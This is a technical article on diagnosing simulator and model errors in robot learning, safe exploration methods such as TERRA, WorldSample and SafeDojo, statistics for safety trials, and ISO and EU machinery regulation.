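A policy that succeeds in the model can fail on the robot. A recording of the failure may show how to correct the model, but the model is not always the cause. In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng gives a test for finding the cause. In his example, engineers have built a simulator of the Stanford helicopter and chosen a cost function, such as the squared distance from the point where the helicopter should hover. A learning algorithm has used them to produce a policy, but it flies much worse than a human pilot.

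If the policy flies well in the simulator and badly in the air, the simulator is wrong. If it flies badly in both, the engineers compare its average cost with the pilot's. Suppose the policy's average cost is 5. If the pilot's cost is 2, a lower cost is possible and the learning algorithm has failed to reach it. If the pilot's cost is 7, the policy has a lower cost but still flies worse than the pilot, so the cost function measures the wrong thing.

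The test assumes that someone can tell whether the policy flies well in the simulator. If a neural network calculates the reward from images, a person should watch the simulated flight as well as check the score, because that network can be wrong too and give a bad flight a high score.

### Finding where the prediction goes wrong

An engineer can find out when an error began by replaying the commands from the real trial in the model. Suppose a robot pushes a box, and the model predicts that each command moves it 2 cm:

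| Command | Measured position | Predicted from the start | Predicted from the previous measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 cm | 2.0 cm | 2.0 cm |
| 2 | 4.0 cm | 4.0 cm | 4.0 cm |
| 3 | 4.5 cm | 6.0 cm | 6.0 cm |
| 4 | 6.5 cm | 8.0 cm | 6.5 cm |
| 5 | 8.5 cm | 10.0 cm | 8.5 cm |

The model's predictions for the whole run, made from the starting state, are wrong from the third command onwards. When the engineer restarts the model from each measurement, only the third prediction is wrong. The model therefore leaves out something that happened during the third command, perhaps a slip of the gripper.

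Replays that involve contact need more care. According to *R2S-Eval* (2026), a small error in an object's starting position can change the moment of contact, causing a movement that worked in reality to fail in simulation. The project's program therefore tries the replay up to eight times, shifting the object by up to 1 cm in each direction and rotating it. If a tiny shift makes the replay succeed, the dynamics may be fine and the measured starting position wrong. But stopping at the first success can also hide a real error in the dynamics.

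The direction of the disagreements can also help identify errors in the model. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), a simulator replayed 192 real attempts to push a T-shaped block and reproduced the outcome of 174. In 17 of the other 18, the real attempt had succeeded and the replay failed. Random errors would probably have been more evenly divided. The paper suggests a slight mismatch in friction and starting positions as the cause.

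To test such a suspicion, the engineer can change one setting at a time. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a program that reproduces a simulated episode exactly, then repeats it with, for example, a different object mass or contact setting. The program always starts from the beginning of the episode, because restoring a state saved after objects have touched can shift the later motion by millimetres or centimetres.

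Once the engineer has found the error, Ng's advice on learning curves helps them choose between collecting more data and changing the model. If the model fits its training data well but predicts new trials badly, and the error on new trials is still falling as data is added, more data should help. If the model fits even the training data badly, more of the same data will not help much.

| What the comparison shows | Likely cause | Correction |
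|---|---|---|
| Errors only in states with few recordings | Too little data | Record more trials there, within the safety limits |
| Errors in well-recorded states, always in the same direction | Wrong physics, or a missing sensor reading | Refit the dynamics or add the reading |
| Different results from the same commands | Random variation, or something nobody measured | Repeat the trial and look for what changed |
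| Correct motion and high reward, but the task is not done | Wrong reward | Change the reward |

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the *performance gap*, the difference in how well a given policy does in them. An engineer cannot copy the real dynamics exactly, and does not need to in order to make the performance gap small. If a rover's model predicts the wrong height for a distant rock that the rover will never reach, correcting the error wastes a trial.

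### Should the robot explore on purpose?

To collect missing data, the robot in Abbeel and Ng's 2005 loop runs only exploitation policies and learns from their failures. Other methods add an exploration bonus for states where new data would improve the model.

A robot can do its task well without learning much. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a robot may hold one pose perfectly while collecting almost no information about how the motion of one joint affects the others. Deliberate movements would provide more information, but they may conflict with the task or with safety.

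Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, analyse when a robot with a teacher needs to explore. Their learner sees N demonstrations but is never told the reward. It has to do nearly as well as the teacher whatever the reward may be, and its mistakes count while it is still learning. They measure *regret*, the learner's total shortfall over K trials compared with the teacher. With a bonus for poorly known actions, the average regret per trial is at most about

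√(H⁴S²A/K) + √(H³SA/N),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. S, A and H are again the numbers of states, actions and steps in a trial.

For a toy system with 10 states, 2 actions and trials of 10 steps, this comes to √(2,000,000/K) + √(20,000/N). With 2 million trials and 20,000 demonstrations, each term equals 1, out of a possible loss of 10. Four times as many trials would halve the first term, because exploration teaches the robot how its body moves. More trials never reduce the second term, which depends on how well the demonstrations sample the teacher's behavior. With only 200 demonstrations, the second term alone equals 10, the largest possible loss, so the formula guarantees nothing.

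With unlimited demonstrations, the learner could copy the teacher exactly and would have no reason to explore. When demonstrations are plentiful but finite, they can still make the model accurate in the states the teacher visits. Shani and colleagues point out that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies only in this case, because it requires on the order of 1/ε³ demonstrations, where ε is the acceptable shortfall. Halving ε requires eight times as many. When demonstrations are scarce, the model can be wrong even in states the teacher would visit, and the analysis favours exploration.

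They also compare how quickly the two approaches learn. The total regret of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm grows roughly as K^(4/5), while that of their own algorithm grows as √K. After K = 100,000 trials, that is 10,000 compared with 316, again ignoring constants. In tests on a small simulated system, averaged over 400 runs for each number of demonstrations, regret was consistently lower with the bonus than without it, even when the initial model came from the demonstrations.

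None of this answers Abbeel and Ng's objection that aggressive exploration may crash a helicopter, because the regret calculation also counts a crash as no worse than one bad trial. A bonus can reduce the number of trials a robot needs, but exploitation policies may do less damage in each one, so the two sides are largely arguing about different quantities. An engineer with good demonstrations and a fragile machine has little reason to add a bonus. A bonus is easier to justify when the robot keeps failing in the same way and its trials no longer improve the model.

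### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

If a program adds an exploration bonus βu to the reward r and subtracts an uncertainty penalty λu, the result is r + (β − λ)u, where u is the uncertainty. The bonus and penalty cancel if their weights are equal, and otherwise the smaller only weakens the larger.

A program can avoid this by applying the bonus to the reward and the penalty to the safety cost, as SOOPER does. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022) does something similar with several sampled models. The program runs the same policy from the same starting state in each model, then uses high estimates of both the reward and the safety cost. The table shows three invented policies, with a safety budget of 5. For simplicity, it uses the highest prediction as the estimate.

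| Policy | Reward in three models | Safety cost in three models | Estimates used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 9, 10, 11 | 1, 2, 2 | Reward 11, cost 2 | Allowed |
| New route | 6, 10, 16 | 2, 3, 4 | Reward 16, cost 4 | Chosen |
| Shortcut | 8, 14, 20 | 1, 3, 9 | Reward 20, cost 9 | Rejected |

The robot tries the new route because it might be much better and all the models predict that it is safe enough. The shortcut's average cost is only 4.3, so a program that used averages would have allowed it.

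*ActSafe* (2024) tested this difference on a simulated pendulum. The full method explored widely and stayed safe while it learned, whereas a version that planned with the average model broke the safety limits. The full method's caution left it with a lower final reward than the unsafe methods.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), the program first expands the region that it can confidently classify as safe, and only then looks for reward inside it. It scores each state by μ + √α·σ, where μ is the expected reward, σ is the uncertainty about it and α sets the size of the bonus for uncertainty. The safety condition also overrides the bonus in Moldovan and Abbeel's method. With the safety level at 1.0, their explorer stayed out of part of a grid world even though the bonuses there were much higher. It entered that part when the level was lower.

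*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies optimism to safety as well. Its exploration policy uses a low estimate of the safety cost, because cautious learners can get stuck with poor behaviour. If an action's predicted cost is 4, give or take 3, and the limit is 5, a pessimistic program counts it as 7 and rejects it, while an optimistic one counts it as 1 and may try it. This can work well in a simulator, but on a real robot it means assuming low harm from actions whose harm nobody has measured.

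### TERRA on a slope of soft soil

Rewarding a robot for exploring anything uncertain can waste trials on things that do not matter for the task. Levy and colleagues designed TERRA (Targeted Exploration for Reward-Relevant Adaptation) to direct the ERNEST rover towards the model errors that affect its progress.

ERNEST is a four-wheeled rover with two motorised joints that can turn and tilt the frame carrying its front wheels. On soft ground, it can crawl by pressing one front wheel into the soil as an anchor and swinging the frame to pull itself forwards. It didn't learn to do this on a soft slope in simulation, because one of its two training courses had ripples and a step but no slopes, and the other had slopes with enough grip for the rover to drive up.

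TERRA begins with a world model trained on one of these courses. Twice a second, a planner compares more than a thousand possible sequences of ten commands, or five seconds of driving. After each command, the program compares the prediction with what the sensors measured and corrects part of the dynamics model to reduce

c₁·(error)² + c₂·(sensitivity × error)²,

summed over all the sensor readings. The sensitivity is the amount by which the task reward changes when that reading changes. If the model is wrong by 0.2 about both the distance travelled and the height of the ground, and the sensitivities are 3 and 0, the two errors count equally in the c₁ term. In the c₂ term, the error in distance counts as 0.36 and the error in height as nothing.

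A separate network, the *loss predictor*, learns to forecast this sum for command sequences the rover has not yet tried. Suppose for one step it gives a 50% chance of a loss of 0, a 30% chance of 0.2 and a 20% chance of 0.8. The expected loss is 0.22. The planner multiplies this by 0.8 and adds the result, about 0.18, to the predicted reward for that step. This bonus shrinks as the model improves, so the rover gradually stops exploring.

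Levy and colleagues tested TERRA in simulation on a 20-degree slope of loose soil, with 100 random seeds for each training course and ten trials per seed. A trial failed if the rover left the permitted strip or did not reach the top within two minutes. By the fifth trial, about 90% of runs succeeded. The table also includes runs without the bonus, without the sensitivity term, and without either. Energy is again the average up to the first successful climb.

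| Version | Trained without slopes: success | Energy | Trained on firm slopes: success | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TERRA | 91% | 50.3 kJ | 89% | 51.6 kJ |
| No bonus | 85% | 56.5 kJ | 85% | 61.0 kJ |
| No sensitivity term | 73% | 80.9 kJ | 86% | 60.4 kJ |
| Neither | 61% | 78.7 kJ | 87% | 57.3 kJ |

The bonus raised the success rate by only four to six percentage points, which could be chance with 100 runs. It also cut energy use by 11 to 15%, a clearer effect, at least for the model trained on firm slopes. For the model trained without slopes, the sensitivity term made a larger difference than the bonus. A rover that tried to climb and corrected the errors that mattered did almost as well as one that also explored, which gives some support to Abbeel and Ng's side of the dispute.

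The team also compared TERRA with four other exploration bonuses. One of them, random network distillation, rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar states. It left the model with a lower overall prediction error than TERRA did, but the rover climbed less well because much of the improvement was in readings that don't affect the reward. When the team added TERRA's sensitivity term to all four bonuses, the rover succeeded in 80 to 88% of runs after training without slopes, so much of TERRA's lead comes from which errors it corrects.

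With so few trials, a program can also correct too much. SimDist updates its whole dynamics network, but doing the same with TERRA's model lowered its success rate from 91% to 68%. On a harder course with ripples of soft soil, TERRA succeeded in only 28% of 25 runs after ten trials, though the other bonuses reached 16% at most.

The real slope was less steep, at 15 degrees, but its soil was damp and kept the ruts from earlier attempts, which the simulator did not model. The rover still needed only three to five trials to reach the top. In the first trial, with the model trained on firm slopes, it hardly turned its front frame and got stuck. By the third, it swung the frame widely from side to side. The team ran no real trials without the bonus, so the hardware results do not show how much the bonus contributed.

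The bonus has no term for harm, so it improves safety only indirectly, by reducing the number of attempts and the energy they use. It may even draw the rover towards soil that could trap it, because a wheel that starts to dig a rut produces large prediction errors, and TERRA's training gives extra weight to large errors. People can lift a trapped rover out of the soil in a laboratory, but nobody could do that for Spirit on Mars.

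The planner can also enforce a separate safety limit. In another simulated test, it subtracted reward when the rover's body rolled more than 10 degrees to one side and rejected any plan predicted to exceed 15 degrees, however large its bonus. Violations of the 15-degree limit fell from 14.2% to 2.4%, while the success rate stayed close to its earlier level, at 88%. One likely reason for the remaining violations is that the planner can reject only the dangerous rolls its model predicts, and the rover explores these areas because the model is wrong about them.

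### Running policies that exploit the model

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) collected corrective data without a bonus. They trained policies entirely inside a learned video model, and when a policy earned an undeserved reward because of an error in the model, they ran that policy on the real robot.

The method uses two models. A large "global" video model accurately predicts what the robot's camera will see, but it is slow. A small "local" model therefore estimates how a slightly different action would have changed the reward, and the program uses these estimates to improve the policy. Calculating them with the global model would take about 25 times as long and require far more hardware.

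In the hardest task, a Unitree G1 humanoid had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. The first video model learned from 16.5 hours of varied, unstructured movement, and the policies soon exposed faults in it. In one, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grip. In another, the box slid towards the hand while the hand was still some distance away. On the real robot, the same commands left the box where it was, and the recording provided data for correcting the model's errors.

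The team did this seven times, collecting between 0.19 and 1.0 hours of data in each round and 4.4 hours in all. After each round, they retrained the model on the original recordings and all the new ones, which makes it less likely to get worse at predicting what it already predicted well. The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 real attempts. A policy that copied 231 demonstrations lifted it in 7, and one trained with PPO in the same video model lifted it in 1. The team's generated videos show that the corrected model no longer makes these mistakes, but the real tests do not include a policy from the uncorrected model, so the effect of the seven rounds on the success rate is unknown.

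The procedure resembles the 2005 loop, but the policies are riskier than a typical exploitation policy. The engineers run each one because the model is wrong about it, so they already know that the robot will not do what the model predicts. Waving a hand near a box is harmless, but if the model had mistakenly let the arm pass through the table, the real robot would have hit the table.

The set-up limited how fast the humanoid could move and which joints the policy controlled. Each command could change a joint's target by at most 0.02 radians. At ten commands a second, that is about 11 degrees per second, slow enough for a person to step in. A separate controller, trained to track body movements, turned the targets into motor commands 50 times a second. The policy controlled only the waist, the right arm and the right hand. The left arm stayed fixed, and the policy did not steer the legs.

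Amigo and colleagues describe these features as part of the task, not as protection for the corrective runs, and they do not report the number of falls or collisions. They conclude that the method allows training without the risk of damaging hardware. That is true of the training inside the model, but not of the 4.4 hours in which policies that exploited the model controlled a real humanoid. An engineer who copies the procedure should first watch each exploit in the model and leave out any that would involve a hard contact on the real robot.

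The team also had a person wear a virtual-reality headset, control the robot inside the video model and look for wrong predictions. The team then recorded real data for those situations. This way of finding faults is safer because a person can skip dangerous movements, but they may never think of the odd ones that an optimiser finds.

### WorldSample and the value of failed attempts

*WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) corrects a video model while the policy is still learning on the real robot. The robot arm starts each task with 20 human demonstrations and then practises, with a person stepping in when necessary. Recordings of this practice train both the policy and the video model.

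The program uses the video model to get more data from each real attempt. It takes a sequence of actions that the arm has carried out, stretches or shrinks each component of the movement by up to 20%, adds a little noise and generates a video of what would have happened. Another network classifies the simulated attempt as a success or a failure. The arm never performs these variations, so a bad one cannot damage it.

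The team measured the model's accuracy by comparing its generated videos with recordings of real attempts that were not in its training data. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises by 10 decibels for every tenfold reduction in the average squared error.

| Training data for the video model | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| General video only | 8.5 dB |
| With demonstrations | 10.3 dB |
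| With the robot's own attempts | 28.4 dB |
| With both | 29.7 dB |

Adding the robot's own attempts to the demonstrations cut the squared error by a factor of almost 90. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the variety of those attempts, which include failures and recoveries. Video can look realistic even when the contact forces in it are wrong, so a low squared error is weak evidence that the model can predict a damaging impact.

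Errors in the generated videos can make the policy overestimate how good its actions are, so the program limits these videos to at most 30% of the training data, and to less while the policy's choices are still very random. It also balances generated successes with generated failures. The table compares WorldSample with HIL-SERL, the method it builds on, averaged over five tasks.

| | HIL-SERL | WorldSample |
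|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 56% | 82% |
| Training steps | 56,000 | 23,000 |
| Training time | 83 minutes | 64 minutes |

The paper's headline figure is a 59% reduction in training steps, but time on the robot, which matters more for wear and supervision, fell by only 23%. The results also varied between tasks. The arm's success rate rose from 63% to 95% at inserting a block into a matching hole, but from 10% to only 42% at moving a ring from one pillar to another.

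On the insertion task, the team tested the limits on generated data. Without the rule that ties the share of generated data to the policy's randomness, success fell to 61%, slightly below HIL-SERL, and a person had to correct the robot during 43% of the running time, compared with 24% when all the limits were in place. Without any of the limits, success reached 86%, but training took 69 minutes instead of 30. The video model reduced how much practice the arm needed, but it did little to reduce the share of that practice in which someone had to step in, which was 27% with HIL-SERL and 24% with the video model and all the limits.

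## Judging whether the robot explored safely

WorldSample reported how much of the robot arm's practice needed human help. A final success rate doesn't show this help or the collisions that happened during training. Judging whether a robot explored safely requires a record of both, starting with the first real trial.

### What a report should contain

The record should separate events during learning from those in later tests, because a robot that causes damage while learning can still end up with a safe policy.

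| Entry | Details to record |
|---|---|
| Violations | Each one, with the policy version and whether the robot was still learning |
| Severity | Peak force or impact speed, length of contact, damage and repair time |
| Near misses | Smallest distance to an obstacle, or highest load as a share of the limit |
| Interventions | Whether a person, a filter or a fallback policy took over, and why |
| Resets | How many, and how many minutes of work |
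| States tested | Starting positions, speeds, surfaces, objects and lighting |

Near misses show how much margin the robot had left. If an arm has a force limit of 20 newtons and reaches 19 in 12 of 50 episodes, it never exceeds the limit, but a slightly heavier object could cause several violations. Interventions can also hide failures. If an operator stopped the arm in 8 of 50 episodes and it never collided, it might have collided in up to 8 episodes without those stops.

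*Practice Is Not Free* (2026) keeps a record of this kind for a robot that practised without resets. Under one rule for retrying, the robot succeeded on 79% of attempts, but failures took up 27% of its execution time. Capping the number of retries doubled the human interventions per success and lowered the successes per minute from 1.20 to 1.05. The comparison covers only 51 minutes of robot time, so it is better evidence for keeping such records than for choosing either rule.

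How people score the trials matters too. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a protocol in which researchers write down the success criteria beforehand, have someone else score the trials, alternate the policies without telling the scorer which is running, and report counts instead of percentages. Safety violations need the same care, since a light brush against a wall is easy to overlook afterwards. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). Even with that gap, there is about a one in nine chance that the second policy is the better one, if every success rate was equally plausible beforehand.

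### A severe event inside a low average

A limit on the average permits one very bad episode among many clean ones. *SafeDojo* (2026) compares its method for teaching robot arms to avoid obstacles with others, including a safety filter called AEGIS. In each of two simulated tasks, AEGIS avoided collisions in 98% of episodes. Contact averaged 0.02 steps per episode when the arm put a bowl on a plate, and 4.64 when it put the bowl in a drawer. All the collision rates in the table are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 episodes per task and therefore one collision in each. The collision in the plate task would then have lasted one step, and the one in the drawer task 232. These figures don't measure how hard the arm pressed.

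SafeDojo's own training avoids this kind of dilution by averaging the predicted chance of contact over only the 16 riskiest steps of each attempt. If that chance is 0.9 for 16 steps and 0.01 for the other 224, the average over all steps is 0.07, which is below the method's budget of 0.2, while the average over the riskiest 16 is 0.9.

Researchers can apply the same idea by reporting the worst episode next to the average. Vignola and colleagues plot maximum cost violations for some of their simulated tests. For the real race car, they show the mean and standard error over three runs, which aren't enough to work out how bad the worst episode was.

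### How much a clean record proves

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
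| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The shortcut is inaccurate for very small numbers of trials. SOOPER's five clean learning runs, for example, rule out only failure rates above about 45% per run. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the number of clean trials needed to bring the bound below 10%, 1% and 0.1% as 29, 299 and 2,995 respectively. A single failure in 30 trials raises the upper bound from 9.5% to about 15%.

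Testing soon becomes impractical when the harm is irreversible. If a collision would destroy the robot and the limit is 0.01% per episode, confirming that the robot stays within the limit takes about 30,000 episodes without a collision, or 42 days of continuous running at two minutes each. Engineers must therefore rely mainly on physical protection, such as a motor too weak to break the part, and use the trials to check that the protection works. *R-BED* adds that a small expected loss never makes an irreversible or prohibited harm acceptable.

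### Trials that are not independent

A learning robot's failure rate can change between episodes, because each episode may run a different policy. Even if the episodes' outcomes are independent, the bound then applies only to the average rate. If a robot runs 299 harmless policies for one episode each, then one that fails half the time, it has a 50% chance of completing all 300 episodes without a failure. The resulting bound of 1% would be far too low for the last policy, which is the one the engineers intend to keep. They should freeze that policy, test it separately and restart the count after every update.

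Trials on the same hardware also share hidden conditions. For example, thirty trials with new gripper pads provide no evidence about worn ones. *Physical AI* lists shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation as sources of correlation. When a robot does several jobs without a reset, each job starts in the state the previous one left. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robot tasks, therefore recommends treating the whole run as the statistical unit, or at least accounting for the dependence between its jobs.

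What counts as a trial depends on the claim. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that the evidence for a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. If a gripper handles ten new objects 30 times each without breaking any, its 300 clean grasps count as only ten trials for estimating whether it will break the next new object, and the upper bound on that probability is 26%.

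Engineers can check their own logs for dependence between attempts. *Practice Is Not Free* tested whether a retry after a failure was more likely to fail than other attempts. It found no sign of this, but had too few cases to rule out a moderate effect.

### SafeDojo on a real arm

SafeDojo trains a vision-language-action policy entirely inside a video world model. One network scores progress in the predicted images, and another estimates the chance of touching an obstacle at each step. The program makes 16 attempts at a time. If their average safety cost is above the set limit, it gives safety more weight in the next update, and otherwise it gives safety less weight.

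The collision examples came from a simulator, which generated 750 colliding and 750 collision-free trajectories for each group of four tasks. Another 50 collision-free demonstrations per task came from the real robot. No exploration took place on the hardware, so the real trials test only the finished policy. These trials used Franka arms on five tasks, with ten trials per task and a box in the arm's path. A trial counted as a safe success if the arm completed the task without touching the box.

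| Task | Successes | Safe successes | 95% interval for the safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto plate | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Apple onto plate | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Bread into toaster | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| Stacking blocks | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 24–76% |
| Stacking with two arms | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 24–76% |
| All | 38 of 50 (76%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 56–81% |

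The intervals come from Wilson's formula. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates the formula's intervals for every possible result of ten trials. The interval for overall task success is 63 to 86%. The results for single tasks are too uncertain to rank the tasks. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends running at least 100 episodes of each task to draw conclusions about individual tasks.

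The six-point gap between the two overall rates reflects only the three trials in which the arm touched the box and still completed the task, so it may understate the collision rate. *SafeDojo* does not report whether the arm touched the box in the 12 failed trials, so the number of trials with contact could be anywhere from 3 to 15. Allowing for chance as well, the true collision rate could be between about 2% and 44%.

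The simulated results suggest that the missing trials matter. Over the 16 tasks with the training layout, the arm hit an obstacle in 27% of episodes. The rate of safe success was only 11 percentage points below the rate of task success, because more than half of the episodes with a collision also failed the task.

Fifty trials are enough for some comparisons. SafeVLA, the next best method on the real arm, had 18 safe successes, and SafeDojo's lead of 34 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 52. WoVR, which trains in a world model without a safety constraint, completed 33 tasks but only 11 of them safely. The trials are good evidence that SafeDojo's policy was safer than these alternatives on these tasks, but not that it is safe enough to use near fragile objects.

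### Testing the uncertainty estimates

*SafeDojo* scores its contact predictor by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen step with contact receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen step without. The scores are good, at 91 to 97%. But ROC-AUC measures only how well the predictions rank the steps, so dividing every prediction by ten would make the robot look ten times safer without changing the score.

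A calibration test compares the predicted probability of contact with how often contact happens. The engineer takes recordings not used in training and groups their steps by predicted probability. Of 1,000 steps with predictions near 5%, about 50 should involve contact. If 150 do, the model understates the risk by a factor of three. Steps from one episode resemble each other, so the test needs many episodes as well as many steps.

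One of SafeDojo's simulated tasks shows why such a test is needed. The average predicted cost over the riskiest steps was 0.101, about half the budget, yet the arm hit an obstacle in 28% of the test episodes. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things, but a reader who took the first for a 10% chance of a collision would greatly underestimate the risk. *SafeDojo* warns that meeting the predicted budget does not establish safety in use.

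For a model that predicts motion, the engineer counts how many errors fall within one and two predicted standard deviations, as in the audit of RWM-U. This is best done separately for free movement and for contact. Suppose two standard deviations cover 99% of the errors in free movement, which makes up 90% of the data, but only 59% of those during contact. The overall figure is then the desired 95%, even though the model is overconfident during contact, when the robot can do damage.

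An alarm based on uncertainty should be tested against real failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines two warning signs: unfamiliar observations and widely varying proposals for the next action. When the alarm required both signs to exceed their thresholds, the method predicted 91% of failures and raised few false alarms. Triggering the alarm on either sign catches more failures sooner, and the paper suggests this version where a failure could hurt someone or damage something expensive. The thresholds come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that here limits how often normal runs trigger the alarm, but not how often the alarm misses a failure.

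### Deliberately altered simulators

A stress test changes the simulator's settings until the policy fails. The engineer can vary friction, payload, motor delay and obstacle positions, first one at a time and then together, and should include values outside the training range. *ROBOGATE* (2026) searches for the *failure boundary*, the combinations of settings at which the policy succeeds half the time, and concentrates its tests there. When failure could cause serious harm, a 50% failure rate is far too high a threshold, and an engineer would want to map where collisions first exceed, say, 1%.

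*ROBOGATE* also sets five conditions that a policy must meet together, including a grasp success rate of at least 92%, at most 3% of objects dropped and no collisions. A policy therefore can't offset a collision with high speed or accuracy. A report of no collisions should still include the number of trials. Three thousand simulated trials without a collision put the upper bound on the collision rate at 0.1%, but only for robots and surroundings that behave like the simulator.

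SafeDojo's second test layout shows that a modest change in obstacle positions can alter how methods compare. The policies had trained with obstacles near the target object, and the new layout moved them further away but into the arm's path. SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA in safe successes shrank from 8.25 percentage points to 0.12. SafeDojo's average rate of safe successes fell only from 53% to 50%, but on one task, placing two mugs on two plates, it fell from 62% to 6%. Five of the six other methods also did much worse on that task, so the new layout probably made it harder in general. The sixth, AEGIS, had only 4% safe successes on it with either layout.

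### Reading a theorem against the machine

A safety theorem applies to a robot only if the robot satisfies the theorem's assumptions, some of which engineers can check. The table covers the assumptions of the theorems behind SOOPER and the method of Vignola and colleagues.

| Assumption | Check on the robot |
|---|---|
| Random disturbances are independent from step to step | Look for runs of prediction errors in the same direction, which a motor delay or a worn gear can cause |
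| The true dynamics differ from the first model by at most a known amount | Ask where the number came from, since no data sheet contains it |
| The uncertainty estimate holds for every state and action | Look for counterexamples in held-out trials; finding none proves nothing about unvisited states |
| The safety budget limits the expected total cost | Compare the budget with the worst episode as well as the average |
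| Each episode begins with a reset | Check whether the robot will have anyone to reset it in normal use |

Putting numbers into the theorem is also revealing. Vignola and colleagues subtract from the safety budget a margin of

ζ·√d·T²·C/σ,

where ζ is the permitted error of the closest sampled model, d the number of state variables, T the number of steps, C the largest cost of one step and σ the size of the random disturbances. With ζ = 0.001, d = 7, T = 100, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, the margin is about 265. The total cost of an episode cannot exceed 100, so no budget could absorb it. A margin of 1 would require a model accurate to about four millionths. When a robot runs with a smaller margin than the theorem demands, its safety record has to come from the trials.

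### Standards and regulation

The International Organization for Standardization published the current edition of ISO 10218-1, its safety standard for industrial robots, on 5 February 2025 (ISO, 2025). The standard covers the robot as an incomplete machine. It excludes robots made before its publication and robots used where the public has access, such as service robots. Its contents list includes risk assessment, emergency stops, speed monitoring, limits on stopping distance, and verification and validation. No clause heading mentions machine learning or AI. Because the headings include no separate category for robots that learn, the maker of such a robot has to show that the stops and limits work whatever the policy commands.

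Part 2 covers the complete installation, and ISO lists integration, commissioning, operation and maintenance within its scope. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* stresses that Part 2 also applies to users who buy the equipment and assemble it themselves. A laboratory that bolts a learning arm to a workbench is in a similar position.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, covers machine learning directly. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Older summaries give 14 January, but an official correction listed by IBF Solutions changed the date. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, six categories of product will need assessment by an independent body. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function.

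Whether the wording covers a robot depends on what its learned part does. A learned safety filter that keeps an arm away from people seems to be covered. A learned policy behind a conventional speed limiter may not be, because the limiter ensures safety. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stopped learning before sale. The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) argues that it does, since the behaviour evolved during training. That is one company's interpretation, and it would bring most machine-learning safety components under the stricter rules. The Regulation also defines "substantial modification" and will require those who modify machinery to assess the risk, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

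*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), it took effect on 27 July, and the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the provisions it must carry over, including the AI Act's articles on automatic logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

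Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply in full. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. It describes a forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect a person and leaves no record that could explain why.
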